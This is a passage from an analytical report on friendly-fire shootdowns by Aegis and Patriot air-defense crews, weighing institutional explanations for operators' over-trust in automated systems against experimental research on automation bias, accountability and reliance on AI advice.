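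The crew could not have known about all the faults in the ship's software. Eyer says the Navy delivered it with undisclosed faults that sometimes delayed Mode 5 IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic warfare reports. Navy officials later confirmed part of this, telling reporters that the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

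This makes Gettysburg different from the 2003 Tornado shootdown, where the most likely fault was in the jet's transponder and the Patriot crew could not see it. The Gettysburg crew's own equipment was failing, and the failures were recorded in their logbook.

### A cruiser that rarely sailed with its carrier

Gettysburg operated with its strike group on seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Over the first three months of the deployment, it was with the group on only 23% of the days when the carrier flew aircraft.

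The two crews had practiced little together. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy had planned a ten-day exercise for the strike group before it deployed, but cut it to two days because there were too few refueling ships on the East Coast. One strike group official told investigators that the group had to tick off each item and move on, and never got to find out what did not work and try something else.

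The planning for December 21 had the same weakness. The carrier's aviators could not recall anyone from the cruiser's air defense staff attending the rehearsal. Gettysburg's crew had a couple of printed slides, which did not show the plan for the defending fighters or the zones where both ships and fighters could engage. Members of the watch team did not know when the jets would leave or how they would return.

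This mattered because the group had split air defense between an officer on the carrier, who controlled the fighters, and Gettysburg, which controlled the missiles. Shukla considers this split a basic error and argues that one commander should control both. A single commander might have helped, but strike groups have long divided the work in similar ways, and one shootdown is not enough to show that doing so is unsafe. The split does require the two ships to communicate constantly, which these two had seldom practiced.

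### The people who could have stopped it

The investigators concluded that sailors across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident." They faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs or not voicing concerns, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*.

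Eyer gives examples from unnamed sources. He says that besides the operator who saw the Mode 5 reply, a sailor on Gettysburg recognized the jet from its radar emissions. The sailor reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not repeat it forcefully enough for anyone to act.

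If this is right, the large team at first worked as intended, because several people with different sources of information independently reached the correct answer. But none of them got it to the captain in a form he could not overlook.

The group used command by negation, so anyone who heard a ship announce a shot and did not object in effect let it go ahead. Just before the first launch, Gettysburg radioed that it was "engaging track GB121 with birds", meaning missiles. To object, a listener had to find the track by its number, recognize it as a jet and speak, all within seconds. Shukla argues that command by negation works only when everyone has a clear picture, and that commanders should have tightened control once they knew that IFF and the data links were unreliable.

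The ship's helicopter crew got no warning either. They were close to Gettysburg when the first missile launched, and the flash overwhelmed their night-vision goggles. The cruiser's crew waved them off but did not order them clear of the area, then fired again with the helicopter still nearby. So the cruiser's crew also failed to coordinate with an aircraft they knew was friendly and had been preparing to land.

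### Whom the Navy held responsible

The investigators mostly blamed Hodges. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to him. They also wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had limited what he could do.

The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges by the information available to him, a stricter standard than that of the 1988 inquiry, which judged Captain Rogers by what he understood at the time. They held that Hodges could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and his crew's skills beforehand. Their standard gives captains a strong reason to ask about faults before a fight, but it can also understate how hard it is to pick out the right information in the minute or so between detecting a track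 and firing at it.

It is unclear whether Hodges lost his job over the shootdown. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him in January 2025. But the Navy also routinely uses "relieve" to mean taking over from someone, and the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) describes a routine handover after he had commanded the ship for almost two years. The Navy says it took "accountability actions" but redacted the names and penalties.

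The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted some of the blame when he signed off on the investigation. "I failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, he wrote, given the state of its equipment and its proficiency. Wikoff thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged a questioning attitude and better backup. He was in a position to see the combined risk of problems that each looked manageable separately. Commanders could have kept the cruiser with the carrier for longer, or required a voice check with the carrier before any shot at an unknown track.

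### Training initiatives and software fixes

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million to correct deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system, including the IFF fault. It had also begun 15 initiatives in its combat training for surface ships and set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to bring lessons from accidents into future training. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

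The software work is the most concrete of these measures. Sailors on more than 30 surface warships had fought in the region, and correcting a fault on all those ships helps crews who never knew their ship had it. But the work fixes only the faults that engineers have found. The Gettysburg crew's larger problem was not knowing which of their systems were working, and that could happen again with a different fault.

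The training is harder to judge because Navy officials gave the number of initiatives but no measure of their effect. A training center also cannot replace the missing weeks at sea with the carrier. That time depends on having enough refueling ships and on commanders not sending the cruiser elsewhere. The Navy also had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea in late 2025.

According to Shukla, the Navy tightened its air defense procedures and sharply reduced flying after the shootdown. Tighter procedures protect returning jets, but they also give a crew less time to stop a real missile.

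### Did human judgment fail, or was it missing?

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Navy organized itself to favor human decisions over the system's. The Gettysburg shootdown fits that argument in a formal sense. Shukla names the air defense coordinator, the tactical action officer and the captain as participants in the decision, and the crew announced the engagement by voice. Nothing in the published findings suggests that an automatic doctrine statement fired the missiles.

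But those three people made their decisions without questioning the track's identity. The investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, much as the Army board had criticized Patriot crews in 2003. Requiring a person to authorize each shot protected the jets only if that person had a reason to doubt the display, and the new watch had not been told the most important reason to doubt it.

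One of the system's safeguards may have reinforced the mistake. According to Eyer, Aegis automatically queries a target before any launch and will not fire if it gets a valid Mode 5 reply. If the system does not block a launch, a crew that trusts this check could reasonably take that as further evidence that the target is not friendly. With IFF failing, the check was much less reliable, but it would have looked the same to the crew.

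Automation bias in the strict sense requires contrary evidence and time to use it. The investigators' finding about information and time meets both conditions, but it covers people across the strike group. The case that the captain himself showed automation bias is weaker, because he had about a minute and the people who reportedly knew better did not get through to him.

The Vincennes crew misreported correct radar data, while the Gettysburg crew trusted identification data that were wrong or incomplete. Telling sailors to trust the system more would not have helped the Gettysburg crew, and the Vincennes crew might not have done better if told to trust it less. Each captain needed someone to tell him which readings were reliable at that moment, and to keep telling him until he responded.

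The Navy's approach depends on practiced teams that know their equipment. Gettysburg's crew had barely worked with the carrier's crew, so a defender of the approach could argue that the ship did not really follow it. That is a fair point about joint training, but the investigators wrote that the sailors had been trained and certified in forceful backup and still did not provide it. Eyer thinks the certification was too lenient because the Navy had too few cruisers to hold one back. If so, the certification was poor evidence of the crew's skill, as it had been for Patriot crews before 2003.

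One night is also a small sample from a campaign in which Houthi forces had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times since October 2023. The shootdown was the most serious friendly-fire incident of that campaign. In February 2024, a German warship fired at an American MQ-9 drone by mistake and missed because of a technical malfunction. Without a count of how many friendly aircraft flew within range of the American ships, nobody can say whether their crews' error rate was high or low.

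## Which institutional features explain over-trust and skepticism?

Patriot and Aegis do similar work in similar modes, so Kahn and colleagues regard them as close to a natural experiment and attribute the differences in how crews treated the systems to the organizations. They describe the Army as having a "bias towards the system" and the Navy as having a "bias towards the human".

Army crews' over-trust is attributed to the automatic default, rote training and Patriot's apparent success in 1991, while Navy crews' skepticism is attributed to the larger identification team, the warnings about IFF and the responsibility the Navy places on the people standing watch.

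They do not say the Navy's way is safer. In the same study they compare Airbus, whose software keeps pilots within fixed limits, with Boeing, whose pilots can override such limits. They conclude that both approaches work if the company applies them consistently and tells pilots about changes. They also write that bad outcomes become more likely when an organization's policies do not match its goals. On that reading, the Army went wrong by keeping a protocol that did not suit the 2003 war.

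Scharre went further, arguing that Aegis crews keep closer control at every stage because they write the system's rules, watch its modes and hold the key that disables the weapons. He called their culture the opposite of the uncritical trust that Army researchers found among Patriot crews, and noted that almost thirty years had passed without another accident like the Vincennes shootdown. But he wrote this before the Gettysburg shootdown.

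Scharre also thinks that more automation might have saved Flight 655, since Aegis should not have fired on it under a well-written doctrine statement. That depends on which conditions the officers wrote into the statement. The force's orders labeled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and the airliner was flying almost straight at the ship. Aegis would have fired if the statement used only identity, course and range. Excluding climbing aircraft would have prevented this, but the officers would have had to think of that condition beforehand.

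### Eight features and the accident evidence

Both comparisons are between what an organization told its crews and what a few of those crews did. The table lists the features that likely link the two. Each grade is a judgment of how well the public record shows that a feature changed crews' reliance on the machine. A "strong" grade would require similar crews, with and without the feature, to have behaved differently more than once, and no feature meets that standard. "Moderate" means that the effect is visible in at least one accident and has some support elsewhere. "Weak" means that the accidents give conflicting evidence, or that the feature affected something other than trust.

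| Feature | Accident evidence for it | Accident evidence against it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default mode | F/A-18C: the automatic setting turned an order to get ready into a launch | People ordered the shots in both Navy accidents, and apparently at the Tornado | Weak |
| Who sets the machine's criteria | Tornado: nobody had fitted the missile criteria to Iraq | Flight 655: the Navy's own labeling rule made an airliner an assumed enemy | Weak |
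| Drill or judgment in training | Both 2003 shootdowns: investigators criticized training that taught speed and trust | The Patriot crew that spared a second F/A-18 belonged to the same force | Moderate |
| Crew experience and turnover | Tornado: a lieutenant just out of training made the decision | Senior captains made the decision in both Navy accidents | Weak |
| Who answers for a shot | Flight 655: the Navy had recently forced out a captain who failed to defend his ship | Gettysburg: the captain was clearly responsible and still fired | Weak |
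| Freedom to challenge | Gettysburg: people who reportedly recognized the jet did not get through | Flight 655: an officer did suggest an airliner, and the captain still fired | Moderate |
| Knowledge of faults | Gettysburg: the new watch did not know that IFF had been failing | F/A-18C: the unit had seen false tracks for weeks | Moderate, and the best supported |
| Rules of engagement | Tornado: the self-defense rule let the crew fire without asking anyone | F/A-18C: the software fired before anyone had decided to shoot | Weak for trust, strong for the decision to fire |

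Default modes and rules of engagement matter a great deal, but they mostly affect what happens after a crew has formed a belief. With the Patriot in semi-automatic mode, the F/A-18C might have survived even if the tactical director had been just as credulous.

The argument about criteria is that people understand rules they have written themselves, and so know when to doubt them. Patriot's designers wrote most of its rules years before the war, but the crew still had some control over them. According to McCarthy, battalion headquarters could have used the radio relay to tell the battery to narrow its missile criteria, and the crew could have typed in the new values. The organization did not use this option. However, the accidents do not show whether writing the rules makes a crew more skeptical, because the published findings do not suggest that a weapons statement fired the missiles in either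 Navy shootdown.

#### Training and experience

The evidence on training is better. The RAF and Army boards both criticized how Patriot crews trained, but they shared evidence, so their findings are not fully independent. Hawley adds that similar errors recurred in later tests when events did not go as planned, as one would expect if crews had learned little beyond routines.

Hawley also gave Scharre a reason the drills persisted. The Army judges Patriot commanders partly by how many trained crews they keep ready, so a commander who makes training harder risks having fewer crews to report. Easy scenarios let the Army deceive itself about how good its people are. If this is right, any unit scored this way, including a Navy one, should drift toward easy tests. The strike group's rushed exercise before Gettysburg deployed fits that pattern.

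Experience explains less than Scharre suggests when he contrasts an Aegis captain with a new Patriot lieutenant. By Scharre's own account, the lieutenant sought a second source before firing on the Tornado, radioing other Patriot units to ask whether they could see the missile. None could, but that meant little because their radars might not have been in a position to see it. Captain Rogers's team on Vincennes had the correct altitude on their consoles but did not use it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, that crew had trained on Aegis for a year, including simulated combat, but had never been in a battle.

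#### Responsibility, challenge and knowledge of faults

Making one person answer for a shot should encourage care, but leaders can punish that person either for firing wrongly or for failing to fire. Captains in the Gulf in 1988 had the recent example of Stark's captain, who had lost his career over hesitating. After Flight 655 was shot down, Hawley told Scharre, senior Aegis officers were "absolutely paranoid" about a repeat. Crews may therefore learn to avoid whichever error last embarrassed the service rather than to match their trust to the machine's reliability.

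In both Navy accidents, someone raised the possibility that the aircraft was harmless, but this did not change the decision. That is fair evidence that effective challenge matters, but it does little to show that the Navy was better at it than the Army, because no comparable public account exists of what soldiers in a Patriot shelter said to one another or were afraid to say.

Knowledge of the systems' faults is the best-supported explanation because it recurs in both services. According to Scharre, the Army's tests before 2003 had revealed the specific error behind the Tornado shootdown, in which the system misclassified an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The battery that shot down the F/A-18C allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because the next day its officers, with the same equipment and training, held fire on apparent missiles.

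The change was partly knowledge and partly shock, and nobody can separate the two. The unit had known about false tracks before the shootdown, but this did not prevent it. Knowing in general that the system makes mistakes is probably not enough. The person deciding needs to know which fault is likely at that moment and what it looks like on the screen.

### Rival explanations

#### A different mission

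Patriot crews in 2003 had a narrower job than Aegis crews usually do. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. That task gives a service good reason to favor automation, whatever its general attitude to machines. The Navy might well have made the same choice as the Army if given the same job, since it too prepares automatic doctrine statements for attacks too fast or too large to handle by hand.

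The mission explains Patriot's default mode better than a cultural bias does. But the mission does not explain why crews did not learn about known classification errors, since crews with only seconds to decide need that knowledge most. A shortage of time also cannot explain all the accidents, since the Vincennes crew misidentified the airliner despite having about seven minutes between detecting it and firing.

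Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, workload and stress can reduce or worsen automation bias, but they leave these factors out of their study's scope. This is a serious gap in a comparison of two services whose crews faced different time pressure and different targets. Their evidence shows that the organizations differed, but it cannot show how much of the crews' behavior those differences caused.

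#### More friendly aircraft

The number of mistaken shots depends on exposure as well as care, as the estimate for 2003 showed. A careful force can therefore have a worse record than a careless one, as in this invented example. The expected number of shootdowns is N × p.

| | Friendly aircraft judged (N) | Chance of a fatal mistake (p) | Expected shootdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force A | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
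| Force B | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |

A force that is ten times as careful as another should still expect ten times as many shootdowns if it tracks a hundred times as many aircraft. In 2003, Patriot crews worked under some of the busiest friendly airspace in recent history. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the aircraft that Aegis crews have tracked in combat, so the Army's two shootdowns within two weeks could have come from crews who were worse than the Navy's, about as good, or better.

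#### Isolated batteries

The crew of a battery with one radar and a poor radio link has few ways to find out that its display is wrong. Two foreign cases described by Bode and Watts suggest that such isolation is dangerous under any doctrine. In 2014 a Russian-made Buk launcher in eastern Ukraine shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, killing 298 people. The launcher was probably operating without the command vehicle and search radar that normally accompany it. In 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1, a short-range system mounted on a vehicle, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176. According to the Iranian commander, the crew could not get through to ask for permission and had about ten seconds to decide.

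The Tornado battery's crew was one of three, each in a different force, that were cut off from the wider air picture, so it is hard to blame the U.S. Army's culture for all three cases. But better-connected crews have also fired on the wrong aircraft, and isolation is partly an institutional choice. McCarthy faults the battalion for letting the Tornado battery operate with a single means of identification. He recommends that the Army reconsider whether to allow batteries to operate this way where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats.

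#### How the services bought their software

Ding (2024) places the decisive choices even earlier, in the way the military develops software. He traces Patriot's malfunction to a "considerable disconnect" between the Army's users and the companies writing its software, and finds similar problems behind the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain.

If Ding is right, two services that buy software in similar ways should have similar accidents, however differently they train. That prediction fits the record somewhat better than the contrast between a trusting Army and a skeptical Navy. Ding's argument accounts for the IFF console that could attach a reply to the wrong aircraft, and for the software faults on Gettysburg. It explains less well why sailors on that ship who knew about some of the faults did not tell the people who needed to know.

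### What a handful of accidents can show

Each service has two widely studied shootdowns. Even if both services had faced equal numbers of friendly aircraft, two accidents each would be too few to compare their underlying accident rates with any precision. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from about 1/14 to 14, so either service's rate could plausibly have been fourteen times the other's.

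Other countries' Patriot units offer a closer comparison, since they used the same system in the same war. The Defense Science Board counted up to 40 American units and 22 from four coalition nations. American batteries were responsible for both shootdowns, but two units picked at random from the 62 would both be American about 41% of the time. The coalition units' clean record is therefore no real evidence that their crews were better trained or more skeptical. Those units were also in different places, with different air traffic.

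Researchers chose these cases because something went wrong. An analyst who finds the same feature in several accidents may think it caused them, but the feature may be just as common among crews who made no mistakes. For example, if 36 of the 40 American batteries had an inexperienced officer at the console, two batteries picked at random would both have one about 81% of the time. An investigator who found inexperience in both shootdowns would therefore learn very little about whether it caused them without checking if it was less common in the other 38 batteries.

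Scharre says that the battery that shot down the Tornado also made about 45% of the war's successful ballistic missile engagements. Its crews reacted quickly and believed their screens in those engagements, as they did when they shot down the Tornado. A researcher who had studied only the successful engagements might have recommended the battery's training to all the others.

#### Hindsight in the investigations

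Hindsight bias makes this worse. An investigator who knows that a track was a friendly jet can easily pick out the clues that pointed to a jet, and the clues that pointed to a missile look like excuses. The crew had to weigh all the clues without knowing which to discard. People also judge the same act differently depending on its outcome. If the object approaching the Tornado battery had been a real anti-radiation missile, the lieutenant's quick shot would probably have earned her praise.

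Hawley saw hindsight bias in the Army board's proposal to reprimand the tactical director, but explanations that blame the organization can have the same bias. Whether repetition looks like rote drill or discipline can depend on whether it was followed by an accident or a victory. McCarthy's method is fairer to operators, but it can shift the bias to judgments of their commanders.

Accounts of the same incident can differ on the facts. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a paper on Flight 655, uses conflicts among the reports, hearings and studies to argue that the military should change how it reconstructs such events. Some of these conflicts affect how harshly a reader judges the crew. For instance, Bode and Watts put four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, while the ship's recordings show about seven.

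Many of the explanations also depend on the same few documents. Kristen Ann Dotterway's thesis, *Systematic analysis of complex dynamic systems* (1992), attributes the Vincennes shootdown to organization and context instead of stress, but takes its data partly from the Fogarty report, as most later accounts do. On the Army's side, Kahn and colleagues, Scharre, and Bode and Watts all rely heavily on Hawley, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

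In a fairer test, experienced officers would get the information a crew had, without the outcome, and say what they would do. Some of the cases would have to involve real missiles. If most of the officers also fired at the Tornado, that would suggest that the crew's personal failings mattered less, and that the training or lack of information they shared with the officers mattered more.

### High-reliability organizations and normal accidents

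Two older theories give different reasons to expect such accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which ran dangerous operations with very few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits these organizations share. Their people take small failures seriously, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line work, and prepare to recover from errors. They also let the person who knows most about a problem decide, regardless of rank.

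The Navy's submarines provide some of the best evidence that an organization can make dangerous work much safer. In 1963, after losing USS Thresher, the Navy began SUBSAFE, a program that repeatedly inspects and tests every part a submarine needs to stay safe throughout the vessel's life. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, but none that SUBSAFE had certified. At the old rate of one every three years, it would have lost about 13 more by 2003. The probability of losing none at that rate was about two in a million, so luck is not a serious explanation. Submarines also improved in other ways, however, so SUBSAFE does not account for all of the gain in safety.

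The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that a failure spreads before people can step in. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the initial failures took 13 seconds. A repair tag hid a light that would have shown that a valve was closed, and the operators took two hours to discover that another valve had stuck open.

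The theories make different predictions about air defense crews.

| Situation | What high-reliability theory predicts | What normal accident theory predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service studies an accident | Similar accidents become rarer | The next accident takes a different route | The Vincennes crew misread good data; the Gettysburg crew trusted bad data |
| Small faults appear | Good organizations report them and act | There are too many for anyone to know which will matter | Patriot's false tracks and Gettysburg's IFF failures did not reach everyone who needed to know |
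| More people check a decision | Someone catches the error | People share the error or assume that others have checked | Warnings on Gettysburg reportedly did not get through |
| Commanders add a safeguard | Risk falls | The safeguard can interact with something else | Putting Patriot launchers in standby made an order to ready them lethal |

The standby order is the clearest evidence for Perrow's theory, because it was meant to prevent a second shootdown but helped cause one. The unreported faults fit high-reliability theory better, because they were ordinary lapses that a more attentive organization could have corrected.

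It is hard to disprove either theory with cases like these. A defender of high reliability can say that a respected organization that has an accident was never highly reliable, and a follower of Perrow can say that an organization with no accidents for decades will still have one. To test the theories properly, researchers would have to measure a crew's habits before anything went wrong and see whether those measurements predicted errors. The certificate in forceful backup that Gettysburg's sailors held was supposed to be such a measurement, but it was a poor predictor of their errors.

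Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, tried to compare the theories using the safety of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the high-reliability view to explain why none had detonated accidentally, but he found a long series of close calls and reluctantly sided with Perrow. In 1979, for example, a training tape left in a warning computer produced a false warning of a Soviet attack, which radars then contradicted. A defender of the high-reliability view could reply that the radars worked as intended.

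Sagan's work also explains why the Navy cannot simply copy its submarine program for Aegis. Nuclear forces must always be able to fire at once and must never fire by mistake, and each demand makes the other harder to meet. An Aegis captain has the same problem on a smaller scale, because waiting too long can get the ship hit, as happened to Stark, and firing too soon can kill civilians, as happened with Flight 655. A submarine crew, by contrast, can usually stop to fix a leaking valve without giving an enemy time to attack.

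Air defense crews also have fewer chances than carrier crews to learn from small errors. Carrier crews launch and land aircraft every day, while air defense crews seldom fire at anything and, in a war, face an enemy trying to confuse them. Scharre, who thinks well of the Aegis community, limits his praise to peacetime for much the same reasons.

Rochlin helped found high-reliability research, but his study of Vincennes describes a "failure of control" in complex military systems, so he did not assume that the Navy's success with carriers carried over to its air defenses. Hawley accepts parts of both theories. He calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents, and also says that Patriot units were not high-reliability organizations in 2003 or in 2017. These views are compatible if Perrow is right that some accidents will happen and the high-reliability researchers are right that habits affect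 how many. Hawley also notes that several highly reliable communities had to build their own cultures, often at odds with the larger organization. That would be hard for Patriot units while the Army keeps transferring their people.

### Has automation hollowed out the operator's role everywhere?

Bode and Watts think automation itself is the main problem, whichever service uses it, because it leaves operators with too little to do in quiet periods and too much in the few seconds that count. They call the remaining human control "meaningless" because the system is too fast and complex for people to deliberate, and because their part in each decision has shrunk over time.

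They also argue that governments have come to treat this reduced role as normal without openly deciding to. American law requires an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defense system uses lethal force but does not define the phrase. Hawley, whose work they draw on, says that in practice the requirement may mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control: operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses; understand the situation around them; and be able to scrutinize the machine's choice before it fires. The crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three. The Gettysburg crew fell short on at least the first two, despite being much larger and using a system that supposedly gives people more control. These shared shortfalls are the best evidence for their claim that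 the problem occurs in more than one service.

Their evidence that automation caused the problem is weaker. All four of their case studies are failures, and they make no comparison with the record of less automated weapons, whose crews can also misidentify aircraft. They say that the degree of human control over the Buk is uncertain and that the Tor-M1 was probably in manual mode. In those two cases, isolation, poor training and fear of attack could explain the shootdowns even if automation contributed little.

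Flight 655 also fits their argument poorly, because the crew were busy and talking constantly rather than supervising passively, and the computer's altitude data were correct. Bode and Watts say in one passage that the display correctly showed the airliner descending, but it was climbing, as they write elsewhere. Like Rochlin, they also make too much of USS Sides, whose crew didn't have Aegis but also weren't distracted by a gunfight.

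Automation and institutions probably shape crews' trust together. Automation turns operators into supervisors, and the institution decides how many supervisors there are, what they know about the system's faults, and whom they can ask. But two Patriot crews with the same kind of automation and the same Army training behaved differently on the night of the F/A-18C shootdown, and the crew that spared a jet had more time to read the flight data.

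## What do experiments show about training, accountability and reliance on automated advice?

The two Patriot crews that tracked the F/A-18s in 2003 differed in more than the time they had, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of time. Experimenters can come closer to isolating a single factor by giving randomly chosen people the same task and the same faulty machine, then changing one thing, such as their instructions or whether they work alone.

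Most participants in these experiments were students or survey respondents, and nobody was hurt when they made mistakes. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a remedy can change behavior than of how much it would do so in battle.

### The cockpit experiments of the 1990s

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier did much of the early work on automation bias, partly for NASA. *Automation*, Skitka's report to the agency from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point.

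Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
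| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the total score while causing mistakes that students without it almost never made. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how bad those mistakes are. With the aid, students did about 13 percentage points better on events it handled properly and about 52 points worse on events it got wrong. If one mistake caused by the aid does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, the aid is worth having as long as the share of events it gets wrong stays below:

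13 ÷ (13 + 52k)

| Harm of a mistake caused by the aid (k) | Largest share of events the aid can get wrong |
|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary mistake | 20% |
| 10 times as bad | 2.4% |
| 100 times as bad | 0.25% |

The values of k are invented, and the formula assumes that people would behave the same way with a better or worse aid. But it shows how judging a system by its average score, as the Army tended to judge Patriot by its record against missiles, can lead an organization to approve a system that is too dangerous to use in the same way around friendly aircraft.

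The students relied too much on the aid even though they underrated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. What people say about a system can therefore be a poor guide to how they use it. The National Intelligence University (2023) found a different mismatch in an experiment with an AI adviser. People said they relied more on its advice when it came with fuller explanations, but their choices showed no such increase. Even if an Army survey found that Patriot crews were skeptical of the system, it would not prove that they checked the display.

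#### Does a second person help?

Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether people resist automation bias better when someone else is also watching. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 48 students did the simulator task alone and 96 did it in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the display while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

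The pairs did no better than the individuals on either kind of error. On average, crews missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31% and watched independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very probably have detected a drop that large, but it could easily have missed a small one. The second person did not work as an independent check, perhaps because of the multiplication or because each student left the watching to the other.

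The same experiment compared ways of warning students about the aid. All of them heard that it was fallible. Some heard only that they could check its instructions, some that they must, and some also got an explanation of automation bias and the errors it causes. For half the crews, the word "verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

| What the students heard | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
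|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.8 |
| They must check the aid | 3.3 |
| They must check it, and how automation bias leads people astray | 2.6 |

The explanation cut these errors by about a third, but neither the order to check nor the word on the screen had a statistically clear effect. None of the measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. This makes sense, because a person can check a wrong instruction but gets no cue when the aid misses an event.

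Practice with failures may work better than a warning. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had seen the automation fail during training were less complacent than people who had only been told it could. This finding supports the Army's decision after 2003 to include incidents like the shootdowns in its training.

#### What if people know how reliable each source is?

In another of Skitka's experiments, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem, each stating how often the computer and the gauges were right.

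Most students followed the more reliable source. The average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer). Skitka concluded that students in the simulator had probably followed wrong instructions because they never looked at the gauges, not because they looked and believed the computer anyway. This is what Jovchevski and colleagues call the weak form of automation bias.

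The students in the simulator had also been told that the gauges were always right, but they heard this before they started and then had a joystick to manage. Those given the engine problem read how reliable both sources were as they made their choice, with no time limit. The difference suggests that knowing about a fault helps people most when they are told of it alongside the doubtful reading. The watch on USS Gettysburg had no such reminder about its identification equipment.

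#### Does accountability help?

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) outlined two studies of accountability, one on students and one on airline pilots, that had different results.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds. These students also checked the aid more often, without slowing down.

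*Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes an experiment with pilots. The researchers told some pilots that their performance would be recorded and that they would be interviewed afterward about how they had used the automation. They told the others that the recording computer had broken, and turned the camera away. These instructions made no significant difference, but pilots in either group who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and missed fewer problems.

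That last result is only a correlation, since careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. The most likely reason the studies differ is that professional pilots already feel responsible for the aircraft, so an interview adds little. If so, naming a ship's captain as the person accountable for a shot may not change much either, because most captains would already consider themselves accountable.

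Accountability can also slow people down. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, a 40-person experiment on working with an AI agent, people who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent but took longer. The experiment did not test whether they caught the agent's mistakes. A few extra seconds could determine whether a battery stops a missile, though they may not matter in managing resources.

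### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Political scientists have since run experiments on a task much closer to air defense. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft.

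In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The experimenters randomly described the adviser as an AI or a human, and as extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomized whether the advice was right.

People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and those who learn more come to understand its limits.

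The pattern is plausible, but it does not show that teaching people about AI would move them along the curve. The researchers measured what people already knew instead of teaching some of them about AI, so people who knew more may also have differed in other ways. Very few knew a lot, since only 25 people answered both AI quiz questions correctly.

The main measure also counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. In the practice rounds, people got an average of 2.65 of five aircraft right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested, so much of the switching may have been sensible.

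#### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents to the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against a guide.

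| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which people switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
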